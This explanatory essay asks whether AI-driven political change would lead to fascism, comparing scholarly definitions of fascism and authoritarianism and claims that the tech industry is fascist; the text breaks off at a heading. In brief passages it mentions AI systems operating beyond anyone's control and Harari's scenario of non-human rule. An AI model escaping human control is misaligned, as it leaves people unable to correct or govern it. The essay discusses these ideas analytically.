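# Would Political Change Driven by AI Lead to Fascism? How Technological and Authoritarian Threats to Democracy Compare

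## The question and the terms it depends on

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and fascism concerns what the technology will do to democracies, to dictatorships and to people's ability to govern themselves at all. On 5 October 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed it before an audience in London with Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who won the 2021 Nobel peace prize, and the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr. The headline of the published extract, The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), quotes his ranking of the dangers: "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human." This ranking combines several questions.

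Whether AI makes democracies more likely to fail is a separate question from whether it makes dictatorships last longer. The two questions concern different countries and require different evidence. For example, cameras and censorship software might be very useful to a government trying to keep power but do little to help anyone take it.

The answer also depends on what kind of rule would follow. A failed democracy can give way to a military junta, or to a ruling party that keeps holding elections it expects to win. Scholars dispute the exact definition of fascism, but the word usually refers to a mass-based, ultranationalist movement that glorifies violence and national rebirth, and many dictators have ruled without one. Finally, the answer depends on whether humans would rule at all. Harari's remark is about the possibility that they would not, and someone could accept it while believing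 that AI poses no threat to any existing democracy.

### Regimes and how they change

Political scientists have fairly settled terms for most of this. A standard source is the yearly survey by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores countries on hundreds of attributes with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats free, fair and recurring elections as the core of democracy. The winners must actually hold power, all adults must have the vote, and parties must be able to form and compete with enough freedom of speech, media and association to keep the contest reasonably level. A country that meets these conditions, such as Poland, is an electoral democracy. A liberal democracy, such as Denmark, also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive, and a rule of law that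 protects everyone's civil liberties equally.

An authoritarian regime is a government that limits opposition and that voters cannot remove through free elections. V-Dem calls these regimes autocracies and divides them into two kinds. A closed autocracy, such as China, holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy, such as Russia, holds them, but they are not free or fair enough to be a real contest. Neither kind needs an ideology, whereas a totalitarian regime tries to control all of social life through an official doctrine, a single party and mass mobilisation. Stalin's Soviet Union is the usual example of a totalitarian regime.

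By this count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The line between them is blurry, and allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies between 74 and 95.

V-Dem listed Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. In April 2026 the country's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost a national election and conceded, as reported in Semafor's *Hungary's Viktor Orbán defeated after 16 years in power* (2026). *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's account of the vote, gives the opposition party Tisza 55.3% and 141 seats, against 36.7% and 52 seats for Orbán's Fidesz. V-Dem's label may still have been right, since an incumbent can lose even an election tilted in his favour. But the term "autocracy" then covers some governments that a large enough majority can still vote out, along with others that no vote could remove.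 A forecast that AI will turn some country into an autocracy could therefore describe a grave outcome or a nearly irreversible one, and forecasters seldom specify which.

The remaining terms describe how one kind of regime becomes another. Democratic breakdown is the end of a democracy, whether through a coup, an invasion or the acts of its own elected leaders. Tunisia is a recent case. V-Dem now lists it as an electoral autocracy, after what Nord and colleagues class as a self-coup, in which a sitting leader overrides the limits on their office.

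Democratic backsliding is harder to define. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defines it as the state weakening or eliminating the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, which is broad enough to include a coup. *Defining Key Concepts*, from the elections foundation IFES, warns that using one word for every deterioration groups very dissimilar cases together, and it divides backsliding into three types, including erosion and breakdown. In the narrower sense that fits most current argument, backsliding is an elected government's gradual weakening of elections, courts, media and rights, which may stop well short of breakdown.

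V-Dem's leading current example is the United States, which in 2025 lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, while the scores for elections held steady. The word "gradual" fits this case poorly, because other countries in the present wave typically took about a decade to fall as far.

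Authoritarian consolidation is the later stage, if it happens, in which a ruler who has escaped democratic limits makes the position secure and lasting. Russia and Türkiye both went through it, and V-Dem records their decline as "finished" because they are now stable autocracies. Orbán did not achieve it in 16 years in office. There is some dispute about how often consolidation succeeds, even without AI. Bermeo thought in 2016 that the backsliding of recent decades was easier to reverse than the coups of the Cold War, and that the dictatorships that followed it were shorter-lived and less authoritarian. V-Dem's later figures are less encouraging, with the number of closed autocracies rising from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. A claim that AI prolonged a dictatorship requires evidence that it would have ended sooner without AI, and these two assessments suggest different baselines for that comparison.

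Digital repression is the use of the internet, social media and AI to watch, censor, manipulate or punish opponents. In the London conversation that The Nerve published, Ressa described information operations in the Philippines, her own country, that exploited free speech to pound their targets into silence. She said that by 2017 women journalists were facing ten times as many attacks as men. Such a campaign counts as repression when a government organises or encourages it, but not when private citizens act on their own, though the victim may be unable to tell which is happening. Elected governments can also practise digital repression, even when backsliding has barely begun.

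### Software that classifies and software that acts

"AI" in these arguments refers to at least two kinds of software. Face recognition and automated censorship rely on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains how such a network learns. Developers give it many examples, and the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths whenever the network makes a mistake. In a network for images, the early layers learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these to identify faces or objects.

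The system's output is a label or a score. A camera system might report a 97% match between a passer-by and a photograph on a watch list, and a text classifier might mark a message as likely criticism of the government. People then decide how to act on the output. An officer who reads an alert, for example, may make an arrest or do nothing.

An AI agent is a general-purpose model, of the kind behind today's chatbots, combined with software that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The user sets a goal in ordinary language. The agent plans a step, uses a tool, looks at the result and plans the next step, with much less human supervision than older software needed. The Safety Report's example is Manus, a commercial agent that can search the web, develop software and buy things online.

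The difference matters politically because an agent could replace more of the people an official relies on to carry out a decision. If an official wants to break a strike, a classifier can sort the strikers' messages, but staff still have to read the important ones, trace the organisers and draw up the orders. An agent with access to the right databases could in principle do much of that work too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also rates agents as riskier than other systems when they malfunction, because people have less chance to step in before the failure does harm.

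Some cases fall in between. A face classifier connected to a gate that locks automatically acts without human approval, and developers can build an agent that asks permission before every step. But an agent chooses among steps that nobody listed in advance, while the gate can do only the one thing its designers foresaw.

Harari uses "agent" in a stronger sense. In London he called AIs "agents, not tools" and contrasted them with nuclear energy, where people decide whether to generate electricity or kill millions. He had made the same point at Davos in January, describing AI as capable of independent learning, decision-making and creativity, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). An agent in the engineers' sense can be much less independent. Its user often supplies the goal, so it may only work out how to achieve what a dictator wants.

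The Safety Report uses the term "loss of control" for a different situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Some existing software can already act, but that alone does not establish the forecast that software will one day rule.

### The popular argument

The case for expecting fascism from AI usually reaches the public in pieces. Put in order, it has four premises:

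1. AI concentrates power.
2. Concentrated power ends democracy.
3. What replaces democracy is fascism.
4. Fascism is the worst that AI could do to politics.

Each of them has its defenders and its critics.

The claim about concentration goes back well before the current generation of AI. *Yuval Harari on Why Fascism is so Tempting* (Danaylov, 2018) reports a 2018 talk in which Harari warned that the revolution in information technology would make dictatorships more efficient and better able to control people. He considered this the greatest danger facing liberal democracy. A more recent version of the claim concerns companies. *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (Hedges, 2026) introduces an interview with the historian Jill Lepore about a small Silicon Valley elite that wants to replace liberal democracy with automated systems. The first fear is that power will concentrate in the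 state, and the second is that it will concentrate among the people who own the machines. A remedy for one could aggravate the other, since breaking the companies' power would take a stronger government.

The claim that concentrated power ends democracy is close to true by definition at the extreme, since liberal democracy consists partly of divided power. In less extreme cases, it is a claim about how politics tends to go. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes a pattern in which leaders and parties that compete in democratic elections use the system's own institutions to gather power, marginalise opponents and disable the checks on them. How far this process can go before it becomes hard to reverse is contested. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Prof. Corrales*, the political scientist Javier Corrales rejects the common view that democratic decline becomes almost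 irreversible once the checks are gone.

The word "fascism", which was easy to find in 2026, first appears in the third premise. Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as the operating core of a "technofascist megamachine" that decides whom to watch, exclude and kill. In KQED's interview *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor on How to Resist 'End Times Fascism'*, the two writers discuss politicians, religious prophets and Silicon Valley billionaires under that heading. Years earlier, in *Why fascism is so tempting*, Harari complained that people use "fascist" as "a kind of general-purpose abuse" or confuse fascism with nationalism.

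Writers tend to assume the last premise rather than argue for it. Hedges comes close to stating it when he says the greatest risk comes from the military-contracting capitalists behind AI, not from the technology itself. The editors who introduce Griziotti's essay dismiss the framing of AI against humanity as tired. Harari denies the premise outright in his London remark.

Each of the first three premises builds on the one before, so all three together are less likely than any single step. Someone who thought each step 70% likely, given the earlier ones, should put the whole sequence at about 34%. If only the third premise failed, the country would still lose its democracy, but to a dictatorship that wasn't fascist. The fourth premise compares outcomes instead of predicting one, so its truth doesn't depend on whether AI leads to fascism.

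The argument also starts from a democracy, but Nord and colleagues estimate that 74% of the world's population, some 6 billion people, lived under autocratic rule in 2025. For those people, the pressing question is whether AI will help their current rulers stay in power, and none of the four premises addresses it.

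## What fascism is, and whether rule through AI would be fascism

Whether a failed democracy gives way to fascism depends partly on what the word means. Scholars have argued about its definition for about a century, partly because there are so few clear cases. Benito Mussolini founded the first fascist movement in Milan in March 1919 and named it after *fascio*, an ordinary Italian word for a political league. Imitators appeared across Europe, but according to Docupedia's *Fascism*, a survey of the research, only the Italian Fascists and the German Nazis set up fascist regimes on their own. With only two examples, it is hard to tell which of their shared features are essential to fascism and which were particular to the 1920s and 1930s.

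### Four definitions

The historian Stanley Payne gives the fullest list of fascism's features. He built on Ernst Nolte, who defined fascism mostly by what it opposed (Marxism, liberalism and, to some extent, conservatism), but also by its supreme leader, party army and totalitarian aims. In Payne's short version, which Docupedia quotes, fascism is a "form of revolutionary ultranationalism for national rebirth". Its mainly vitalist philosophy prizes will and action over reason. It relies on extreme elitism, mass mobilisation and the *Führerprinzip*, or unconditional obedience to a leader. It values violence "as an end as well as means" and tends to treat war and the military virtues as normal.

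If fascism is defined by a checklist, a single missing item can rule a movement out. The Italian historian Renzo De Felice refused to put Fascism and Nazism in one category because he thought racism was foreign to the Italian movement. Research since the 1990s has undermined his example by documenting the Fascists' own racism, which was murderous in Libya and Ethiopia, but the problem with checklists remains.

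Roger Griffin, a British political theorist, reduced the list to one idea. His 1991 book *The Nature of Fascism* defines fascism as a political ideology whose "mythic core" is "a palingenetic form of populist ultra-nationalism". Palingenesis means rebirth. Fascists in this sense believe that their nation has decayed and that a revolution will revive it, though their uniforms and enemies can vary from country to country. Griffin's definition is much easier to apply than Payne's list, but it treats fascism as a set of beliefs, and some historians doubt that the beliefs mattered so much.

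The American historian Robert Paxton is the best known of them. Paxton (1998), in *The Five Stages of Fascism*, pointed out that Mussolini's first programme called for votes for women, an eight-hour day and heavy taxes on war profits, little of which resembles what he did later. Paxton therefore studied what fascists did, and he found that it changed as they got closer to power. He distinguished five stages:

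1. Intellectuals and militants create a movement.
2. The movement takes root as a party that matters in national politics.
3. It gains power.
4. It exercises power, in competition with the existing state and the old elites.
5. It either radicalises or loses its drive and subsides into ordinary authoritarian rule.

Most movements never got past the first stage. In the 1998 article, Paxton defined fascism by its function, as a system of authority meant to strengthen the "unity, energy, and purity" of communities where people blame liberal democracy for division and decline. His later book, *The Anatomy of Fascism*, defines it as a form of political behaviour in which people obsessed with their community's decline or humiliation form a mass party of nationalist militants. The party works uneasily with traditional elites, abandons democratic liberties, and uses violence without legal or ethical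 limits to cleanse the nation and expand it. A lone dictator with fascist opinions would not meet this definition, because it requires a mass party working with traditional elites.

The novelist and scholar Umberto Eco, who grew up under Mussolini, doubted that fascism had an essence. In *Ur-Fascism*, Eco (1995) compared the word to "game", which covers activities that resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. If four political groups have the features abc, bcd, cde and def, each resembles its neighbours, but the first and last have nothing in common. Eco listed 14 typical features of fascism, including a cult of tradition, the treatment of disagreement as treason, an appeal to a frustrated middle class and an obsession with plots. He thought one of them was enough for fascism to "coagulate around it". He also admitted many were typical of other kinds of despotism, so his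 list is more useful as an early warning than as a way of classifying governments.

### Dictatorships that are not fascist

In 1964, the Spanish sociologist Juan Linz developed the idea of the authoritarian regime as a distinct type to describe Franco's Spain, which was neither a democracy nor anything like Stalin's Soviet Union. Linz and Stepan repeat his four-part definition in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*. An authoritarian regime has "limited, not responsible, political pluralism", so some independent groups survive, but those in power do not answer to voters. It has "distinctive mentalities" rather than the elaborate guiding ideology of a totalitarian regime. It does not mobilise its population much, except at certain points in its development. Its leader or small ruling group faces no clear formal limits on their power, but behaves fairly predictably in practice.

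These lines are blurred. Some Spanish critics insisted that Franco's regime had been totalitarian in its early years. In *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, Linz granted that the Falange, Spain's fascist party, had totalitarian ambitions, but stressed that the regime had limited pluralism from the start. Brooker notes in *Non Democratic Regimes* that Linz also accepted that some authoritarian regimes had ideologies.

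Mobilisation is the part that matters most for AI. Paxton uses it to distinguish authoritarians, who prefer a passive population, from fascists, who try to manufacture enthusiasm. The New York Review of Books, discussing Paxton's book, gives Portugal's dictator António Salazar as an example of the authoritarian preference. The distinction is about what rulers want, and they may not achieve it. Paxton cites a detailed study which concluded that public opinion in Bavaria under the Nazis was atomised and passive.

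Totalitarian rule is more ambitious than either. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that its essence is terror combined with ideology. An ordinary tyrant uses terror to defeat opponents, but a totalitarian regime continues it after they are gone, to make independent action impossible for anyone. She called Hitler's and Stalin's rule totalitarian, but not Mussolini's.

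Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave a more concrete account in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), which lists six traits:

- an official ideology covering all of life
- a single mass party, usually under one man
- a terroristic police
- a near-monopoly of mass communications
- a near-monopoly of effective weapons
- central direction of the economy

They thought modern technology had made the two monopolies possible. No seventeenth-century king could speak to every household at once or deny his subjects weapons that matched his army's. If they were right, technology has been part of totalitarian rule from the beginning, and AI would add to the control that radio and machine guns first made possible.

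Fascism and totalitarianism overlap but are not the same. Stalin's Soviet Union was totalitarian but not fascist, and Nazi Germany was both. Mussolini's Italy was fascist by definition, but Eco thought its ideology was too weak and confused to make it fully totalitarian.

By the 1980s, the authoritarian category had become too broad to be much use. Linz and Stepan calculated that it would have to include 116 of the 125 countries that were not established democracies, so they added two types. A post-totalitarian regime is a totalitarian one that has lost its fervour, as happened in most of the Soviet bloc after Stalin. The official ideology survives as a ritual, and the rulers settle for acquiescence. The Hungarian leader János Kádár said that those who were not against his party were for it. In a sultanistic regime, such as Haiti under the Duvaliers, one person rules at whim through relatives,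 friends and hired enforcers, and people obey out of fear or for personal reward.

### Four test cases

A hypothetical one-party state uses AI to predict dissent. Its software searches messages, purchases and travel records for people who seem likely to organise a protest, and the police visit them before anything happens. The party avoids rallies because any crowd is a risk. This isn't fascism by Paxton's or Payne's definition, since the rulers don't want a mass movement. Griffin's definition would fit only if a populist myth of national rebirth were central to the ideology, and an official slogan about national greatness probably wouldn't be enough. The state does treat disagreement as treason, which is on Eco's list. The better label is authoritarian, or post-totalitarian if the party still recites an old ideology. Linz and Stepan point out that post-totalitarian regimes killed fewer people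 than Stalin did, but that security services such as the East German Stasi were sometimes more pervasive than his.

An elected leader at the head of a nationalist movement might use AI to search opponents' tax records for irregularities and to flood critical journalists with automated abuse. Fascism is a real possibility in this case, but the use of AI has little to do with whether the label fits. The label would be the same if clerks and letter-writers did the work. It depends on whether the movement's members use violence, whether established elites cooperate with it, and whether it promises to replace liberal democracy with a new order. If none of these is true, the leader may still be seriously damaging democracy, but "backsliding" is a better term for that.

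When a company runs a city's benefits, transport and emergency dispatch by software, residents may be unable to find out why the system refused them something, and they cannot vote the company out. But the company has customers instead of followers and no particular interest in the nation, so it is far from meeting any of the stricter definitions of fascism. Coeckelbergh (2026) nevertheless argues in *Technofascism* that digital technologies and their governance mirror features of fascism.

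The last case is a ruler with automated police and no followers. Cameras would find offenders, software would determine the punishment, and machines would carry it out. No such government exists. It would have the police, the weapons and perhaps the control of communications that Friedrich and Brzezinski described, but no mass party. Arendt might have called it tyranny. Linz and Stepan's sultanistic type is the nearest match, though even a sultan's enforcers are people who expect something in return.

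| Definition | One-party state that wants quiet | Elected leader of a nationalist movement | Company running services | Ruler without followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton: fascist? | No | Possibly, if militants use violence and elites cooperate | No | No |
| Griffin: fascist? | Only with a populist myth of rebirth | Yes, if it promises rebirth under a new order | No | No |
| Payne: fascist? | No | Only if it also glorifies violence and the leader | No | No |
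| Eco: fascist? | Some features | Many features | Few features | Some features |
| Linz and Stepan: authoritarian? | Yes, or post-totalitarian | Not while voters can remove the leader | No, unless it controls the state | Closer to sultanistic |
| Friedrich and Brzezinski: totalitarian? | Only with an all-embracing ideology and a centrally run economy | No | No | No |

### Doing without the crowd

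Only the nationalist leader in these cases needs a large following. Historical fascists depended on crowds, militias and a party. If AI lets a ruler do without them, the resulting dictatorship could be harsher than fascism without being fascist.

The militias did work that their supporters thought the state was failing to do. When farm workers struck in northern and southern Italy in 1920 and 1921, Mussolini's blackshirted squads beat the organisers and broke the strikes. Paxton dates the Fascists' rise as a serious party from this campaign. France had similar strikes in 1936 and 1937, and a similar group, the Greenshirts, was eager to help break them. But the French police put the strikes down themselves, so the landowners did not need the Greenshirts, who remained a minor group. Paxton's comparison suggests that fascist militias flourish where the state looks weak. By the same reasoning,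 software that made the police better at finding strike leaders would reduce the need for such militias.

Followers also made trouble for the leaders who relied on them, because they wanted jobs, privileges and wars, and some still believed in the early radical programme. Mussolini feared his own local bosses and their squads. According to *Touchstone Texts* (Hause, 2020), a review of Paxton's book, the commander of the Nazi storm troopers in Berlin was so angry at Hitler's deals with the old order that he had his men wreck the party's headquarters there. A dictator might well prefer software to followers if it could do the same work.

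Some rulers would still want to look popular. *Umberto Eco Makes a List of the 14 Common Features of Fascism* (2016) reproduces Eco's list, which includes "selective populism", in which leaders present the emotions of a chosen group as the voice of the whole people. Eco predicted in 1995 that this would happen through television or the internet. Leaders could now use chatbots that pose as enthusiastic citizens, without needing a real group at all.

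The claim that such a regime would be harsher than fascism combines two claims. One is that it would be harder to remove. Dictators who depend on other people can lose their support. The king of Italy dismissed Mussolini in 1943. Linz and Stepan argue that the East German and Czechoslovak regimes collapsed quickly in 1989 partly because middle-ranking security officials had doubts about shooting protesters. A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have less to fear, but it is a large assumption that AI could replace them.

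The argument for the other claim, that rule through AI would be crueller than fascism, is weaker. The Nazis murdered about 5.7 million Jews and millions of other people. Paxton traces the extremes of that violence to a war of conquest in the East, which freed the party's organisations from most of the limits they had faced in Germany. A ruler who only wanted to silence people would lack some of those motives. But nobody around him could refuse an order, so his victims' fate would depend entirely on what he wanted.

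### Why a movement may still come first

One reply is that a ruler has to gain power before he can automate anything. In a democracy, somebody who wants to control the police and the databases usually has to win office first, and a nationalist movement is one way to do it. No fascist party ever won a majority in a national vote, as Hause notes, and neither Hitler nor Mussolini took office by a coup. Conservative politicians brought them into government because they wanted the votes and physical force that their followers provided, and thought they could control the leaders. AI might make it easier to find supporters and hold their attention, but a would-be ruler would still need them.

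The movement could then become unnecessary, and something like this has happened without AI. Paxton describes Mussolini's regime as subsiding toward routine authoritarianism once he had established the dictatorship in 1925–26. Franco kept Spain's small fascist party subordinate to the traditional state, and Salazar crushed Portugal's fascists after copying some of their techniques. Better surveillance might make it even easier for a leader to stop mobilizing his supporters, in which case "fascist" would describe how he came to power but not how he governed.

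Mussolini's later career complicates this story. He went back to mobilising Italians for the invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, with racial laws and a campaign to create a "new man". Wars of conquest required enthusiasm as well as obedience, so a ruler planning one might want his movement back. He would need it less if machines could do more of the fighting.

The reply also applies mainly to democracies. A party that already runs a state can buy surveillance software without recruiting anyone, and a general can seize power with soldiers who share no ideology. The argument that AI leads away from fascism is stronger for these regimes, though the people living under them may be no better off.

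### Who counts as a fascist now

The dispute over how the word is used today has centred on Donald Trump. In December 2015, the news site Vox asked specialists whether he was a fascist, and Paxton, Griffin and Payne all declined to call him one. Griffin's reason, which followed from his definition, was that Trump was not calling for America's democratic institutions to be abolished and replaced with a new order.

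Paxton changed his mind in January 2021, after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. He wrote in *Newsweek* that Trump's encouragement of violence to overturn an election had crossed a red line, and that the fascist label now seemed necessary. In a 2024 interview with *The New York Times Magazine* he stood by that judgment, though he doubted that using the word was politically useful. The change was consistent with his method, because he defines fascism by behaviour and Trump's behaviour had changed. A historian who defines it by a programme of rebirth would not have to reconsider until such a programme appeared.

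Other historians were not persuaded by the attack on the Capitol. Richard Evans, who has written a three-volume history of Nazi Germany, argued in the *New Statesman* that same month that Trump was not a fascist. He pointed out that interwar fascists had wanted to militarise their whole society for foreign conquest, and he saw no such project in Trump's America. Evans thought the comparison would lead people to respond as if they faced the threat of the 1930s, when they faced a different kind of threat.

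Some critics object to loose use of the word "fascism" more than to any one comparison. Kotkin (2026), in *The strange afterlife of fascism*, complains that the *Washington Post* and others see fascism in almost anything Trump does, from immigration enforcement to a proposed victory arch. Scholars have had similar worries for decades. Some wanted to drop the word from research, and Paxton called it "the most banal of epithets" in 1998. He kept it because no other word described a new development of the twentieth century, the rise of hard nationalist dictatorships that won popular followings in countries that had seemed to be on the way to democracy.

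People also disagree about whether Vladimir Putin's Russia is fascist, largely because they use different definitions. Liberties' *Eternal Fascism* finds all 14 of Eco's features in Russia. That is a serious criticism of the regime, but it doesn't prove that the regime is fascist, because Eco thought many of these features were common in other despotisms. Applying Paxton's contrast would instead mean asking whether the Kremlin wants to mobilize Russians or keep them passive.

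## The claim that the technology industry is itself fascist

Several writers call the technology industry fascist, and some apply the word to AI itself, though a company that ran a city's services by software would not meet any of the stricter definitions of fascism. These writers usually use the term "technofascism" for an alleged union of technology firms, engineers and an authoritarian state. The term was in use by the 1990s, when the American journalist Michael Malone warned that "we could be headed for technofascism", according to The Statesman's *Towards techno-fascism*.

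People who call the technology industry fascist disagree about what is fascist about it. Some point to an alliance between companies and a government, others to what some billionaires believe, and others to how the software works. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others.

### The planners of Manchuria

The version of this claim with the most historical grounding concerns Japan. In *Planning for Empire* (2011), the historian Janis Mimura used "techno-fascism" to describe the work of the "reform bureaucrats", officials in Japan's economic ministries who thought a modern industrial state was too complicated to leave to party politicians or profit-seeking owners. They got the chance to act on this view in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China that the Japanese army seized in 1931 and turned into a nominally independent state called Manchukuo.

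Kishi Nobusuke, the best known of the group, arrived in 1936 to run Manchukuo's industrial policy. A five-year plan set targets for the coal, steel and vehicles that the army would need in a major war. To meet them, the planners brought in Nissan, then a fairly new conglomerate, which moved to Manchukuo and became a development company half owned by the puppet government. Business managers ran the factories, the state decided what to build, and coerced Chinese labourers did much of the work. KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, a podcast episode that discusses Mimura's book, describes the result as a fusion of the public and private spheres. In this account, the technocrats held the real power, although Japan still had an emperor.

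Kishi took these methods home and in 1941 joined the cabinet that led Japan into war with the United States. He and his colleagues also wanted to separate ownership of Japanese companies from management. The established business houses fought that plan and weakened it, so even in Mimura's own example, much of industry resisted the planners.

Mimura saw a parallel in Donald Trump's second inauguration, in January 2025, which the heads of several of the largest technology firms attended. Mimura thought something more ambitious was under way than an effort by these executives to get lower taxes and lighter regulation. In Mimura's view, engineers and other technical experts would have a special role in government, and the state would pursue an aggressive industrial policy at the expense of liberal norms.

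The comparison fits the experts' confidence in their right to govern better than it fits the economics. Manchukuo's government put up half the capital for its main industrial company, while the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which Trump announced that January, was to rely on private investors. Kishi was a career official who enlarged the bureaucracy, whereas Elon Musk was a company owner who came to Washington to shrink the federal one. Historians also dispute whether wartime Japan was fascist. Paxton, whose definition of fascism requires a mass party, concluded in *The Anatomy of Fascism* that it was better understood as an expansionist military dictatorship.

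### Arguing from resemblance

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on any one government. He starts from the classic literature on fascism, authoritarianism and totalitarianism. His first premise is that digital technologies, including AI, have introduced forms of control, organisation and ideology that strikingly resemble those of historical fascism. His second is that fascist, populist and authoritarian politics are rising in the West at the same time, and that the two developments increasingly intersect. He concludes that the technologies, their governance and their political context mirror features of fascism, and that people should therefore resist them and change how society develops and governs technology.

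A practice can resemble fascism without being distinctively fascist. A workplace where software tracks every worker's movements and nobody can appeal against its decisions is a bit like Mussolini's Italy, but it is also like East Germany or a strict nineteenth-century cotton mill. The case for the word "fascism" has to rest on features that other kinds of domination lack, such as a mass party or a cult of violence. The verb "mirror" also leaves open whether the technology helps to cause the politics, results from it or only looks like it. Coeckelbergh's practical conclusion does not depend on settling these questions, because people have reason to resist control they cannot challenge whether or not it is fascist.

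### Whether the machines are fascist

In *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (2019), Dan McQuillan, who teaches at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that machine learning has political tendencies that come from its mathematics, whatever its owners intend. A training program turns each case into a list of numbers, which serve as coordinates, and then finds the boundary that best separates one class of cases from another. A welfare office might use such a program to separate claimants who are likely to commit fraud from the rest.

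The boundary is based on correlations in past data, which don't show why anyone ended up on one side of it. Conditions that everybody shares don't affect the calculation, because they don't distinguish one person from another. If a factory closure impoverished a whole town, the closure would have no effect on how the program ranked the townspeople. McQuillan fears that officials will then act on the prediction before anyone has done anything wrong. He calls the result "algorithmic callousness", and he doubts that a human reviewer would prevent it, since the reviewer works for the same institution. He also sees an affinity with right-wing populists, who reduce social problems to the innate characteristics of certain people and propose to exclude them.

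Dan McQuillan's 2022 book, *Resisting AI*, uses Griffin's short definition of fascism and argues that AI "lends itself to 'fascization'" because of the way people now organise its techniques, institutions and ideology, according to Cabello Fernández-Delgado's review, *Dan McQuillan, Resisting AI* (2024). The book does not go as far as calling AI fascist. McQuillan used stronger language after Trump returned to office. *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* calls the technologies that the far right uses "innately anti-worker, anti-democratic, and racially supremacist".

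The essay's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Musk and his staff cut federal agencies in 2025. They wanted to review all 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days, and by the second day they had a tool for it. The tool was an ordinary language model with written instructions to mark contracts for diversity programmes as "munchable", or fit to cancel, and to spare those that directly supported patient care. The example is alarming, but it doesn't show that the model had innate politics. Someone wrote the political aim into its instructions in plain English, and could as easily have written the opposite. The model made the review faster, which matters politically because a slower review gives courts and legislators more time to object.

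In *Resisting AI*, their review of the book, Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) admire its explanation of machine learning but find the link with fascism tenuous. They point out that most of its criticisms are familiar ones about bureaucracy. They are more interested in a passing remark that AI amplifies social conflicts which fascism "will claim to solve". On that reading, AI would be one cause of a fascist movement but need not be fascist itself. Evidence on jobs and inequality could help test this idea.

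The German technology writer Jürgen Geuter goes further than McQuillan's book and calls AI a fascist artifact. He relies on the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a passage that OSnews quotes with approval, Geuter describes AI as a machine for replacing truth with whatever a technology elite wants it to be. He compares this with how fascism replaces debate with belief in power and the leader.

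A blog reply, flyingpenguin's *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, uses the same maxim to argue against him. Beer himself designed Cybersyn, a central computer system to coordinate Chile's nationalised economy under Salvador Allende. If a system's purpose is what it does, Cybersyn was socialist because a socialist government used it, and its politics depended on who was in charge.

The reply also uses a distinction from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 article by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Some objects are political because someone designed them to be. Winner's example was the overpasses on the roads to Jones Beach in New York, which the official Robert Moses supposedly built too low for the buses that poorer families used. Others, such as the atom bomb, are political because no society can run them without a centralised chain of command. Geuter classes AI with the bomb, but flyingpenguin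 argues that his evidence, mostly about who owns and finances the leading models, shows only that AI resembles the overpasses. Apertus, a language model that two Swiss public universities trained from scratch, can run on a private computer with no connection to its makers.

One such model refutes the claim that AI can exist only under fascist or corporate control. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that AI favours whoever can afford to build it, since few institutions could pay to train a leading model. *Artificial Intentions* (2026) applies Winner's theory to AI in government and makes a similarly limited claim, that AI creates demand for particular data, expertise and infrastructure, and that partnerships with companies may deepen private power as a result. But central control isn't the same as fascism. The atomic bomb needs a central command structure, and both democratic France and the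 communist Soviet Union built one.

### Running a country like a company

Gil Durán, a journalist who once handled communications for Democratic politicians including Kamala Harris, focuses more on what the industry's leaders believe. His book *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy* (2026) examines a model for running a technology-saturated country like a corporation. According to Depth Perception, which interviewed Durán, the prominent investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen support this model. Times of San Diego lists charges against technology billionaires that include spreading disinformation, spending huge sums to sway elections and trying to dismantle the federal government.

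The main theorist of corporate government is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger whom Thiel has funded. According to Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, Yarvin considers democracy a fiasco and wants a "national CEO" to run the state. One of his plans would divide the world into small territories, each owned by a sovereign corporation. The corporations would compete for residents as if they were customers, and anyone dissatisfied could move. His other plan, the "butterfly revolution", is a forceful takeover of the existing government that would privatise it and give the executive total authority. Durand Folco believes that DOGE began carrying out this plan, and notes that Vice-President J. D. Vance acknowledged Yarvin's influence in 2024.

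These ideas are plainly anti-democratic, but they are an odd kind of fascism, because a world of competing corporate territories has no nation to be reborn and its customers are not expected to join a mass movement. The billionaires' reading is even weaker evidence. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 lists among its heroes F. T. Marinetti, the Italian futurist who called war "the world's only hygiene" and influenced Mussolini. Third Bit (2026) presumes that Andreessen understood the association. He may have, but his list also includes Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace. The manifesto also attacks central planning, which Kishi favored, on the grounds that "centralization will starve you to death".

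### Lepore's artificial state

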